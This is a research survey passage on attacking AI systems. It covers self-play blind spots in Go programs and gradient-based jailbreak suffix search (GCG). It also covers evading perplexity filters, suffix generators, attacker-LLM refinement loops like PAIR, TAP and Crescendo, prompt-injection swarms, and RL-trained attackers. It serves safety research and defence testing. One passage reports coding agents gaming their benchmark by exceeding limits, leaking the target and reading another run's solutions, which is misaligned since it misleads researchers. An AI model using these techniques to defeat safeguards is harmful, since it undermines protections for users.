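An idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proof does not cover large networks trained for a limited time. Both sides of a self-play game misjudge the same positions. If neither recognises that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, and its owner may go on to win. That win then trains the network to judge the ring safe.

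*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looked for this kind of error in AlphaZero, the self-play method KataGo builds on, using games where a program can calculate perfect play. It found positions where the player to move would lose against perfect play but won in self-play, so the network was training on wrong answers produced by its own mistakes. Giving the network extra information about the structure of the game made it play much better in one of the games, but did not always reduce these errors.

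Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause of KataGo's weakness and consider self-play a likely one. They did not train a strong Go program in any other way, so they can't separate the effect of self-play from that of deep learning in general. Their results also suggest that a lack of practice does not fully explain the weakness. The hardened programs were trained on many rings but still misjudged new ones that differed only in size, position or the shape of the stones inside, differences that hardly matter to a person. Image classifiers have adversarial examples without any self-play, so KataGo may be failing to generalise for some of the same reasons.

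The obvious test would be to train a Go program to superhuman strength against a varied population of opponents, or with the methods researchers have used for poker and Stratego, which aim more directly at strategies that are hard to exploit. Some evidence from other games suggests that the choice of opponents matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained new attackers against frozen agents and found that an agent trained in a single-player setting was easier to exploit than almost all those trained by two-player methods.

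*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports less encouraging results from testing five learning algorithms, mostly on small poker games, against an adversary that could remove some of an agent's available actions. All five were brittle, including simple ones that use a table of values instead of a neural network, and further training did not help them recover. But no Go opponent has this power, and an agent that loses its best moves will do worse however well it has trained.

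## Searching for jailbreak text with a model's gradients

Meta's open model Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would affect the loss. But replacing one token with another is not a small change, so a gradient computed at the old token may be a poor guide to the loss at the new one.

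Researchers first got around this with models that had no safety training. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes short strings that cause errors when added to almost any input. Some of these strings are nonsensical and make GPT-2 produce offensive output. Chatbots trained to refuse were harder to attack, and some papers reported that automatic search could not do it reliably.

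### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the search work with a method called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that the program can change. The attacker can't write out the harmful answer in advance, and many different answers would do, so the program lowers a loss based only on the answer's opening, a few words in which the model agrees and restates the request. A model that begins by agreeing will usually go on to give the rest of the answer.

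Write *x* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *y*₁ … *y*ₕ for the tokens of the chosen opening. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the three tokens of a short opening probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. A loss of zero would mean the opening is certain. The opening restates the request so that the search can't succeed with a suffix that cancels the request and substitutes a harmless one the model will comply with.

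GCG gets slopes for text by treating each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Swapping tokens changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the change in the loss is roughly the second entry's slope minus the first's. A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for all 640,000 possible swaps in a 20-token suffix.

The estimates are rough because they assume the loss changes in a straight line over the whole jump, so GCG uses them only to shortlist the 256 most promising replacements at each position. It then picks 512 of the shortlisted swaps at random, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, makes the best swap and starts again. For example, suppose the loss is 2.0, and the gradient predicts that one swap will lower it to 0.5 and another to 1.6. If the measured losses turn out to be 2.3 for the first and 1.7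 for the second, GCG chooses the second.

The 500 steps of a standard run therefore take 256,000 evaluations of the model, plus 500 gradient calculations. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) give a total of 513,000 for attacking two models together, twice the 256,500 for one. They say the attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a variant in which a trained predictor replaces the gradient calculation, but at these settings the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computation, and checking candidates accounts for nearly all the rest.

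Zou and colleagues first tried to make a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's models, and on 57% with Llama-2. AutoPrompt, the closest earlier method, succeeded on 25% and 3% with the same number of evaluations. The only important difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position before testing any swaps, while GCG compares swaps at all 20 positions.

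They also searched for universal suffixes, which work on many requests. The program sums the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones. On 100 requests that the search had not used, the resulting suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2.

Other groups have had much less success with the same attack on Llama-2. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) measured success rates of 23% on 30 requests and 39% on another 100, about half of which they had chosen for being difficult. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) measured 1%. The requests and judges differed, and the standing instructions that preceded the user's message probably did too, so a success rate for GCG is hard to interpret without those details.

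### Why a low loss can still end in a refusal

GCG keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and discards the rest. Liao and Sun tested the discarded suffixes and found that many worked, while some with a very low loss failed. In the failures, the loss was concentrated on the first token of the opening.

Suppose an attacker wants the model's reply to open with ten particular tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99, for a loss of 3.09. Another gives all ten a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 3.57. GCG selects the first suffix because its loss is lower, but the model will almost never start the way the attacker wants. It will probably start with a refusal instead, and the high probabilities of the later tokens apply only if the first token is right. Paulus and colleagues divide each token's loss by its position, which changes the totals to about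 3.0 and 1.0, so the second suffix is selected.

When Liao and Sun tried every candidate from the search, success on Llama-2 rose from 20% of requests to 77%, with an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes for each request they broke. Part of the rise comes from counting a request as broken if any one of 192,000 attempts works. With so many attempts, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will count some failures as successes.

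In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the model's internals to learn why some suffixes are more universal, meaning that they work on many more requests. Chat software adds a few fixed marker tokens after the user's message, before the answer begins. A language model passes information between positions through a mechanism called attention, and GCG suffixes work largely by dominating the information that reaches those markers. The suffixes that dominate most are also the most universal. The researchers used this finding to make GCG's suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases, with no extra computation. Suppressing this dominance at least halved the attack's success and did little harm to the model's usefulness.

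### Do the suffixes work on closed models?

The result that drew most attention was transfer. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on two Vicuna models, and on those two plus two models called Guanaco, then tried them on 388 harmful requests to commercial chatbots:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best single short suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
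| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row favors the attacker, who gets four tries, and PaLM-2 also gave eight answers to each prompt. GPT-4 complied 13.1% of the time when the user just told it to begin by agreeing, so the suffixes raised its compliance by less than the table suggests. Still, it was new for a program to produce text that often worked on systems it had never queried.

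Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why their suffixes worked so well on GPT models. Transfer improved during the first half of the 500-step search, then declined while the loss on the open models was still falling, a sign that the suffix had begun to fit quirks of those models.

Later tests gave the claim little support. When Liao and Sun tested later versions of the models with stricter judges, GCG's single best suffix succeeded on 12% of requests to GPT-3.5 and none to GPT-4. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested 13 open models and found transfer between them poor and inconsistent. Models whose safety training consisted only of imitating good answers, such as Vicuna and Guanaco, were easy to attack, while those trained on people's preferences between answers were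 very hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes built directly on them. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-2, which had preference training, but it fits the 1% that Paulus and colleagues measured.

Some suffixes do transfer, and Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict which. Models trained to refuse tend to represent refusal as a direction in their internal activity. Transfer was more likely when the request alone activated that direction weakly, and when the suffix pushed the activity further away from it. On this account, a suffix transfers when it weakens a representation of refusal that both models have, and a milder request needs less of a push. It seems safest to treat transfer as a property of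 particular combinations of suffix, request and model, not of GCG in general.

### Filtering out gibberish

GCG's suffixes are strings of unrelated word fragments and punctuation, which makes them easy to spot. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of *n* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If it gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability at every position, the perplexity would be 32,000. Paulus and colleagues measured perplexities between 81,000 and 114,000 for GCG's suffixes, so the model gives the tokens in them a probability below 1/32,000 on average.

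Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocks any prompt with a perplexity above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plain harmful requests, so that the filter reacts to strange text rather than harmful subjects. On five open models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts got through. The filter also blocked about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% in a version that checks every stretch of ten tokens separately. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to reject outright, but thought the filter could flag prompts for closer checking.

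An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss and search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent. Jain and colleagues tried this with GCG, but it could not achieve both. When fluency counted for a tenth of the loss, the suffixes nearly always passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the ten-token version, and they jailbroke the models no more often than the plain requests did. An attacker working on images would expect to satisfy two such conditions easily. Jain and colleagues left open whether filtering is a stronger defence for text than for images, or whether the search methods of 2023 were just weak.

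Later work suggests that GCG's prompts have high perplexity because its search is weak. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tests defences on a deliberately easy task, stopping a model from writing the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary GCG prompts from natural ones, but suffixes built to pass the filter had a lower perplexity than the natural prompts. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG on the same scale. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) proposes candidates with a diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in many positions over several rounds. The candidates are fluent from the start, and the search needs no gradients from the target model.

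Attackers can also exploit the averaging by lengthening the prompt, since 20 tokens of gibberish raise the average much less in a prompt of 200 tokens than in one of 40. Liao and Sun did this by repeating the harmful request several times, and reached 80% success against a perplexity filter that had reduced GCG's success rate to zero. The ten-token version of the filter should be much harder to fool this way, since it never averages over the whole prompt.

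A perplexity filter therefore stops attacks that produce gibberish but little else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google, reaches a similar conclusion. Its filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable text but poorly against an attack that wrote normal sentences. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, by contrast, a filter that checked the model's responses worked against both kinds of attack, cutting the success rate of the fluent suffixes from 76.9% to 17.5% and that of GCG's suffixes from 64.7% to 8.5%.

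### Models that write the suffixes

A GCG run takes tens of minutes to hours, and the attacker has to repeat it for each new request. The attacker can instead train a generator once and use it many times, as with adversarial images.

Liao and Sun trained a generator, AmpleGCG, on suffixes that GCG had found. They ran GCG on 445 harmful requests, tested all the candidate suffixes and kept the 318 requests for which at least one suffix worked on both Vicuna and Llama-2. They then trained a copy of Llama-2 to produce a working suffix for a given request. AmpleGCG generates 200 suffixes in about four seconds. For 99 of 100 new requests, at least one of the 200 worked on Llama-2, though on average only 11 did. Trying 200 suffixes for every request took six minutes in total, compared with 122 hours for separate GCG searches.

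Much of that gain comes from having many suffixes to try. When Liao and Sun saved 257 universal suffixes from an ordinary GCG run and tried them all, the attack succeeded on 94% of the same requests. The generator had a clearer advantage on closed models. After training on suffixes from four open models, it succeeded on 92% of requests to a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 with 200 attempts each, compared with 56% for 140 saved GCG suffixes. On GPT-4, it succeeded on only 6% of requests, and on 12% with 400 attempts each.

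Paulus and colleagues trained their generator, AdvPrompter, to write readable suffixes, such as a phrase that presents the request as part of a lecture. The loss for a suffix *q* is

*L*(*q*) = *ℓ*(*y* | *x*, *q*) + λ · *ℓ*(*q* | *x*)

The first term is the token-forcing loss with more weight on the early tokens. The second term is low when an ordinary language model assigns the suffix a high probability as a continuation of the request, and λ sets its weight.

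Ordinary gradient training cannot be used on the generator because its output consists of discrete tokens, and gradients do not pass through them. Paulus and colleagues instead alternate between two stages. In the first, the generator proposes 48 possible next tokens. The program measures the loss for each, keeps a few promising beginnings and extends them to as many as 30 tokens. In the second, the generator trains on the best suffixes found so far, which improves its proposals for the next round. The first stage needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients. When the text has to be readable, few tokens are plausible at each position, and testing a small number of them directly is enough.

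Training AdvPrompter took about 16 hours on two graphics processors, after which it generates a suffix in one or two seconds. A single GCG search took around 20 minutes, so AdvPrompter saves time overall after roughly 50 suffixes if the hardware is comparable. With ten tries per request, it jailbroke Vicuna on 87.5% of new requests and Llama-2 on 7.7%. The Llama-2 rate rose to 46.1% when AdvPrompter had first trained on suffixes made for a larger Vicuna. With one try, the three rates were 33.4%, 1.0% and 12.5%. The suffixes had perplexities of 7 to 159, far too low for a filter to block them without also blocking normal text.

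A fluent suffix can change what the request means, a problem that gibberish mostly avoids. In one case, a suffix turned a request for help with cyberbullying into a question about recognising it, and the model's harmless answer counted as a successful attack because it contained no refusal phrase. A stricter judge lowered the success rates by 10–15% for both AdvPrompter and the older attacks. *GASP* (2024) criticises AdvPrompter for adapting too little to each target and for searching inefficiently. GASP's generator starts from a stock of coherent suffixes and then adjusts to live feedback from the target.

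### Coding agents that rewrite the search

Most work since 2023 has tried to improve GCG. *TAO-Attack* (2026), for example, discards replacements that would not move the input in the direction the gradient indicates, then ranks the rest by how far they move it. It reports 100% success on three models. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) varies the position of the adversarial tokens in the prompt. Papers tend to compare their methods with a few predecessors at their default settings, so it has been hard to tell how much the methods have improved.

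*Claudini*, first posted in March 2026 and revised that November, compared 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026 under the same conditions. Of these, 21 swap tokens directly, eight search over blends of tokens and then convert the result back into text, and four use no gradients. The researchers removed most of the parts specific to jailbreaking, keeping a few that were central to a method, and used each method to try to make a model output a random sequence of tokens, which mainly tests how well the method searches. Each method was limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. On a model with seven billion weights and 50 tokens of text, that allows about 140,000 evaluations, a little over half of a standard GCG run.

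With default settings, GCG came eighth out of 33, with an average loss of 4.43 over five models, and about ten methods derived from it did worse. The researchers then gave an ordinary tuning program 100 trials to find better settings for each of 25 methods. Tuning lowered GCG's loss to 3.26, matching the default score of TAO-Attack, which had come second. So an attacker could gain about as much by tuning the 2023 method as by switching to one of the best newer ones at its default settings. Methods that rely on jailbreak-specific tricks were at a disadvantage in this test and may do better at jailbreaking.

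Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also used the 33 methods as a starting library, then wrote and tested new algorithms within a fixed budget. The longer runs each produced more than a hundred versions. One run of 189 versions targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open content filter. Its best algorithm succeeded on 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

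In a second run, the agents developed algorithms only on the random-token task, using small open models. The best algorithm by Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.26 on new targets for one of these models, compared with 2.45 for the strongest tuned baseline. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, the model gave each target token a typical probability of about 77%, compared with 9% for the baseline.

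The researchers then used the algorithms, unchanged, for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the hardened model on which success rose from 82% to 100%. That test had 50 cases, so the improvement was nine more successes. Algorithms by Claude and by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, both reached 100%, and the best from GPT-5.5 in Codex reached 92%. On a smaller version of the target, with eight billion weights, Claude's algorithms reached 84% and Kimi's reached 92%.

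Claude's best new algorithm had an average loss of 1.85 over the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned baseline. But on Llama-2 its loss was 4.49, worse than both untuned GCG (4.15) and tuned GCG (3.05), even though Llama-2 was one of the models used during development.

The agents' main strategy, and the source of most of their gains, was to merge parts of two or more published methods. Most versions only adjusted the settings of an earlier version. The most original ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as changing a few tokens at random after a period without improvement. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect that their setup is partly responsible, because an agent had to run each attack from beginning to end and couldn't test half-formed ideas.

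The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions of the attack on the safeguard model, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random starts and begin each run from the previous run's best suffix. The reported loss fell sharply, but the suffixes did no better on new targets. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could solve the random-token task with almost no searching by putting the desired output in the input. In another run, the agents started with only GCG instead of the full library, to show how much they depended on the library. During that run, Codex discovered that a Claude run was using the same processors, read its solutions and began building on them, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Anyone automating this kind of research evidently has to test the results on targets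 the agents have never seen.

All of these algorithms need the target's weights. The random-token task also ignores fluency, so a perplexity filter might well catch the resulting suffixes. The results matter more immediately for testing defences, and *Claudini* argues that a new defence should at least survive agents that are free to work on breaking it.

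## Language models that write and refine jailbreak prompts

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can have another language model write the prompts. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022. In their largest test, the attacker model wrote half a million questions without receiving the target's answers, so it couldn't use those answers to refine its questions. Fewer than 4% of the questions worked.

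Later systems mostly keep the same attacker, target and judge roles, according to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). Many of them, however, let the attacker use the results of its earlier attempts. One way is to retrain the attacker on those results, which Perez and colleagues also tried, according to *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). The attackers described here keep their weights fixed and improve only because the program adds earlier attempts and their results to the text the attacker model reads before writing the next prompt.

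### Refining a single prompt

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, repeats a cycle. The attacker model reads the harmful request and instructions about its role, then writes a prompt. The target receives only that prompt, in a new conversation, so it doesn't receive the earlier failed attempts. A judge scores the target's answer, and the program gives the answer and the score to the attacker model.

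Several of these searches usually run in parallel. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used five searches of five rounds each, or 25 prompts per request. The searches share no information, so a promising one gets no more attempts than an unpromising one.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) concentrates on the most promising prompts. In the version that Panfilov and colleagues used, the attacker model first writes seven prompts. The program keeps the two with the highest scores, has the attacker write three variations on each, and keeps the best two of those six. After four rounds, it has also sent 25 prompts. If one opening prompt draws a partial answer and the others draw flat refusals, PAIR uses one of its next five prompts to follow up the partial answer, whereas TAP uses three of its next six.

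When Panfilov and colleagues changed PAIR's judge but kept the same attacker, the chance that at least one of the 25 prompts worked hardly changed. A better judge only made it more likely that the top-rated prompt worked. They tested this with two small attacker models, which may have made little use of the judge's scores. The result may not apply to TAP, which uses the scores to choose which prompts to keep.

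### Spreading the attack over a conversation

Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024, begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful request in small steps. Each prompt to the target includes the conversation so far. If the target refuses, the program deletes that exchange from the target's conversation, and the attacker model, which keeps a record of the refusal, tries a different step.

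Published comparisons disagree about whether conversations work better than single prompts. With about 25 attempts per request, Panfilov and colleagues found TAP the strongest attack overall and Crescendo weaker than PAIR, although Crescendo did relatively well on the more resistant targets. They attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that Crescendo did better than TAP on Meta's Llama Scout. Crescendo had a 100% success rate with an average of 9.4 trials per goal, while TAP reached 96% with 25.4. But 85% of all attacks on that model succeeded, so it is too easy a target for a good comparison of the methods.

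### Keeping a library of strategies

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every request, even when an earlier trick would work again. Several newer systems save what they find. In *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model summarises each attempt as a strategy and files it by the judge's score out of ten. It classes strategies that score ten as effective, others that score above five as promising, with notes on how to improve them, and the rest as approaches to avoid. For each new request, the program finds the saved strategies whose original requests were closest in meaning and gives the attacker model three from each group.

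They tested this on HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful requests, with ten attempts per request. The success rate averaged 80.6% across eight target models, compared with 34.6% for TAP and 30.7% for PAIR. *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead generates strategies through a structured debate between an attacking model and a defending one.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, started with a library of 16 known tricks, such as role-play and translation. For each attempt, the program chooses the trick with the highest value of

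average rating + 0.45 · √(log *N* / *n*)

The average rating is the mean of the judge's ratings for that trick on that category of request. *n* is the number of times the program has tried the trick on the category, and *N* is the total number of tries across all tricks. The second term favours tricks with few tries, because their averages are less certain. Suppose one trick averages 3.0 out of 5 after 16 tries and another averages 2.9 after 4. The first gets a value of 3.19 and the second 3.29, so the program tries the second.

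With ten attempts per request, the success rates on HarmBench were:

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 48.3% | 22.0% | 37.3% | 25.8% | 39.7% |
| TAP | 64.3% | 10.8% | 51.0% | 31.5% | 54.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 28.8% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 10.3% | 29.6% |
| 16 tricks, random order | 82.2% | 19.6% | 52.6% | 30.1% | 60.7% |
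| 16 tricks, chosen order | 89.3% | 26.8% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 68.1% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from having varied tricks to try, since even trying them in random order beat TAP on average. On AdvBench, an older collection of 520 requests, TAP did better than random order (70.9% against 63.9%), while the chosen order reached 72.0%. Saving strategies does not guarantee success, as AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system that builds its own library, had the lowest average in the table.

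In a second stage, a model analyzes the failures and writes new tricks. This raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench from 13.9% to 62.5%, compared with 45.2% for PAIR with the same limit of 30 attempts. But the program kept a new trick only if it worked on a request on which the earlier ones had failed, so the 62.5% partly measures how well the tricks fit the requests used to develop them. Wen and colleagues also tried seven of the most productive new tricks on fresh requests from the same collections. With one attempt each, the tricks worked 36.2% of the time on average against the models they were developed on.

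Results for the same attack can vary widely between papers. TAP succeeded on 36.0% of requests to GPT-4.1 in *ASTRA*, but Wen and colleagues measured 64.3%. Both papers used HarmBench, ten attempts and GPT-4o as the judge. The attacker models or the judge's instructions probably differed, and either difference could make a new method look much better than TAP.

### Reasoning models as attackers

All of these systems rely on a surrounding program to organise the attack. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026, first posted in August 2025), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver did without most of that program. Their attackers were four reasoning models, which plan in hidden text before they answer. Each attacker received a harmful goal and a set of instructions, then talked with a target for ten turns. Four attackers, nine targets and 70 requests gave 25,200 replies. Three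 models, two of which also served as targets, rated each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

The headline success rate was 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-rated reply in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. If every pairing had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of requests would succeed at least once (1 − 0.9³⁶), so the headline rate is a poor measure of how dangerous a typical pairing is.

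Success rates varied widely among the attacking models. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Qwen3 often told the target what it was planning, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-rated reply to at least one attacker on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61.43% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, or two requests.

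When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-rated reply to only 4.28% of them. The conversations clearly made a large difference, but persuasion doesn't explain the whole gap, because each request had 40 chances to succeed with each target in the main experiment (four attackers with ten turns each) and only one when asked directly.

A second control gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, an attacker that does not reason before answering, and only four of 900 replies to it got the top rating. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential for a high success rate. Reasoning alone is evidently not enough, because replies to Qwen3, a reasoning model, had an average rating of 0.55, lower than the 0.885 for replies to DeepSeek-V3 on a smaller set of requests.

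The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. They did not seem able to succeed when given only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target. The full instructions suggested persuasive techniques, and the attackers mostly kept to those.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models gets better at defeating the safety training of earlier ones. But newer models may also be harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues measured both effects by running PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a simple persuasion attack on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Their 22 attackers were versions of open models that no longer refused to take part, so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics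 to law.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's exam score approached the strongest attacker's, then steeply once it exceeded that score.

To describe this with a formula, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score or success rate *p* to log-odds:

logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

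This is zero when *p* is 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The capability gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For each target, they fit a straight line:

logit(success rate) = *k* · δ + *b*

Converting back to percentages turns the line into an S-shaped curve, which is close to 100% when the attacker is far more capable than the target and close to zero when it is far less capable. The slope *k* sets how steep the curve is. The constant *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, so it reflects how well protected the target is for its level of capability.

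Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama-2 and the smallest Llama-3) departed from the general trend by resisting attackers far more capable than themselves. For the smallest Llama-2, *b* is −4.15, so an equally capable attacker would succeed less than 2% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, *b* is 2.98, and such an attacker would succeed 95% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's training made it refuse too readily, sometimes even when a request was harmless, and that the Llama-3 model had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the trend. Safety training can therefore outweigh a large gap in capability, though it probably made Llama-2 somewhat less useful.

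The paper also forecasts how well human testers will do against future models. It assumes the testers would score 89.8% on the exam and uses a median line with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. By this formula, a human tester would succeed about 91% of the time against a model that scores 60%, and 31% of the time against one that matches the human score. The rate would fall to 11% against a model that scores 95% and to less than 1% against one that scores 99%.

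The timing of this decline is very uncertain. The paper lists separate fits for 23 targets besides the four outliers. Their median *b* is 1.23, and only one is as low as −0.79. With the median value, the human tester would succeed 77% of the time against an equally capable model and still 47% of the time against one scoring 95%. The fits are also poorest for some of the strongest targets, which matter most for a forecast. The curve accounts for around 80% of the variation in success rates for most Qwen2.5 models, but only 29% for OpenAI's o3.

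A general exam is also an indirect measure of skill at attacking or resisting attack. Attackers' success rates correlated more closely with their scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, than with those in science and engineering. This fits the idea that jailbreaking depends on persuasion, but capable models do well in nearly every subject, and multiple-choice questions don't test persuasion directly. Exam scores also don't reflect the effort a developer puts into safety training, as the Llama models show. A model trained specifically to attack others might be much better at it than its score suggests.

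### Tests on newer models

The closest test of the forecast on 2026 models involves prompt injection, not jailbreaks. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues built 100 scenarios. In each, a model uses software tools for a task, and one tool returns text that the attacker has altered. The attack succeeds if the model then takes a specified action unrelated to the task, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. These actions are mostly harmless, so a model can't pass the test just by recognising harm.

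Sixteen agents running on the same attacker model searched for each injection, sharing notes and a ranking of the best attempts. Within 150 attempts, they succeeded in the following shares of scenarios:

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
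| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The Gemini results, which exclude Google's external filters, largely match the capability-gap study's predictions. The weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Argon, but Argon sometimes succeeded against itself, and its rate rose to 34% with up to 320 attempts. Every attacker jailbroke the three open models at the bottom of the table more than 90% of the time, despite those models' high scores on general benchmarks. They are much easier to jailbreak than their capability suggests, unlike the early Llama models, which were much harder.

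Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that single persuasive prompts worked in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 but 7.63% on Fable 5.1. TAP's success rate on Fable 5.1 was within one percentage point of that. These rates are per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying would succeed on a larger share of requests.

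There is less evidence about human testers. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks people wrote for a public prompt-injection competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model trained as an attacker did far better than the human attacks from that competition. Both results rely on existing human attacks, so neither shows how well skilled testers could do with new attacks on the newest models.

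Kurakin and colleagues also found that an attacker can improve a great deal without becoming more capable in general. Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no saved strategies, and in 95% when the program saved each new successful strategy for later scenarios. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the same change raised the success rate from 9% to 39%. People also learn from their own successes and each other's, so a forecast that represents human testers' ability with a fixed exam score probably underestimates them.

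## Training a language model to attack

Unlike saving strategies in a library, training changes the attacker model's weights, so it becomes more likely to write prompts like those that succeeded for every later request.

Let *A*(*p* | *b*) be the probability that the attacker model writes prompt *p* for a harmful request *b*. Let *H*(*p*) be the value of the prompt, meaning the judge's average rating of the target's answers to it. Training tries to maximise the average value of the prompts that the attacker writes,

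*J* = Σ *A*(*p* | *b*) · *H*(*p*)

summed over all possible prompts and then averaged over the requests. Suppose an attacker model only ever writes two prompts for a request. It writes the first 30% of the time and the second 70%, and the first has a value of 0.8 and the second 0.1. Then *J* is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31. If training makes the split 40% and 60%, *J* rises to 0.38.

The attacker's weights appear only in *A*. To update them, the attacker needs the gradient of *A*, which it can compute on its own hardware, and an estimate of *H*, which it gets by sending prompts to the target and rating the answers. No gradient has to pass through the target, so the target can be a commercial service or a model protected by filters.

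### Rewards and preference pairs

Reinforcement learning raises *J* directly. Many recent systems use a version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which the attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request and each prompt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

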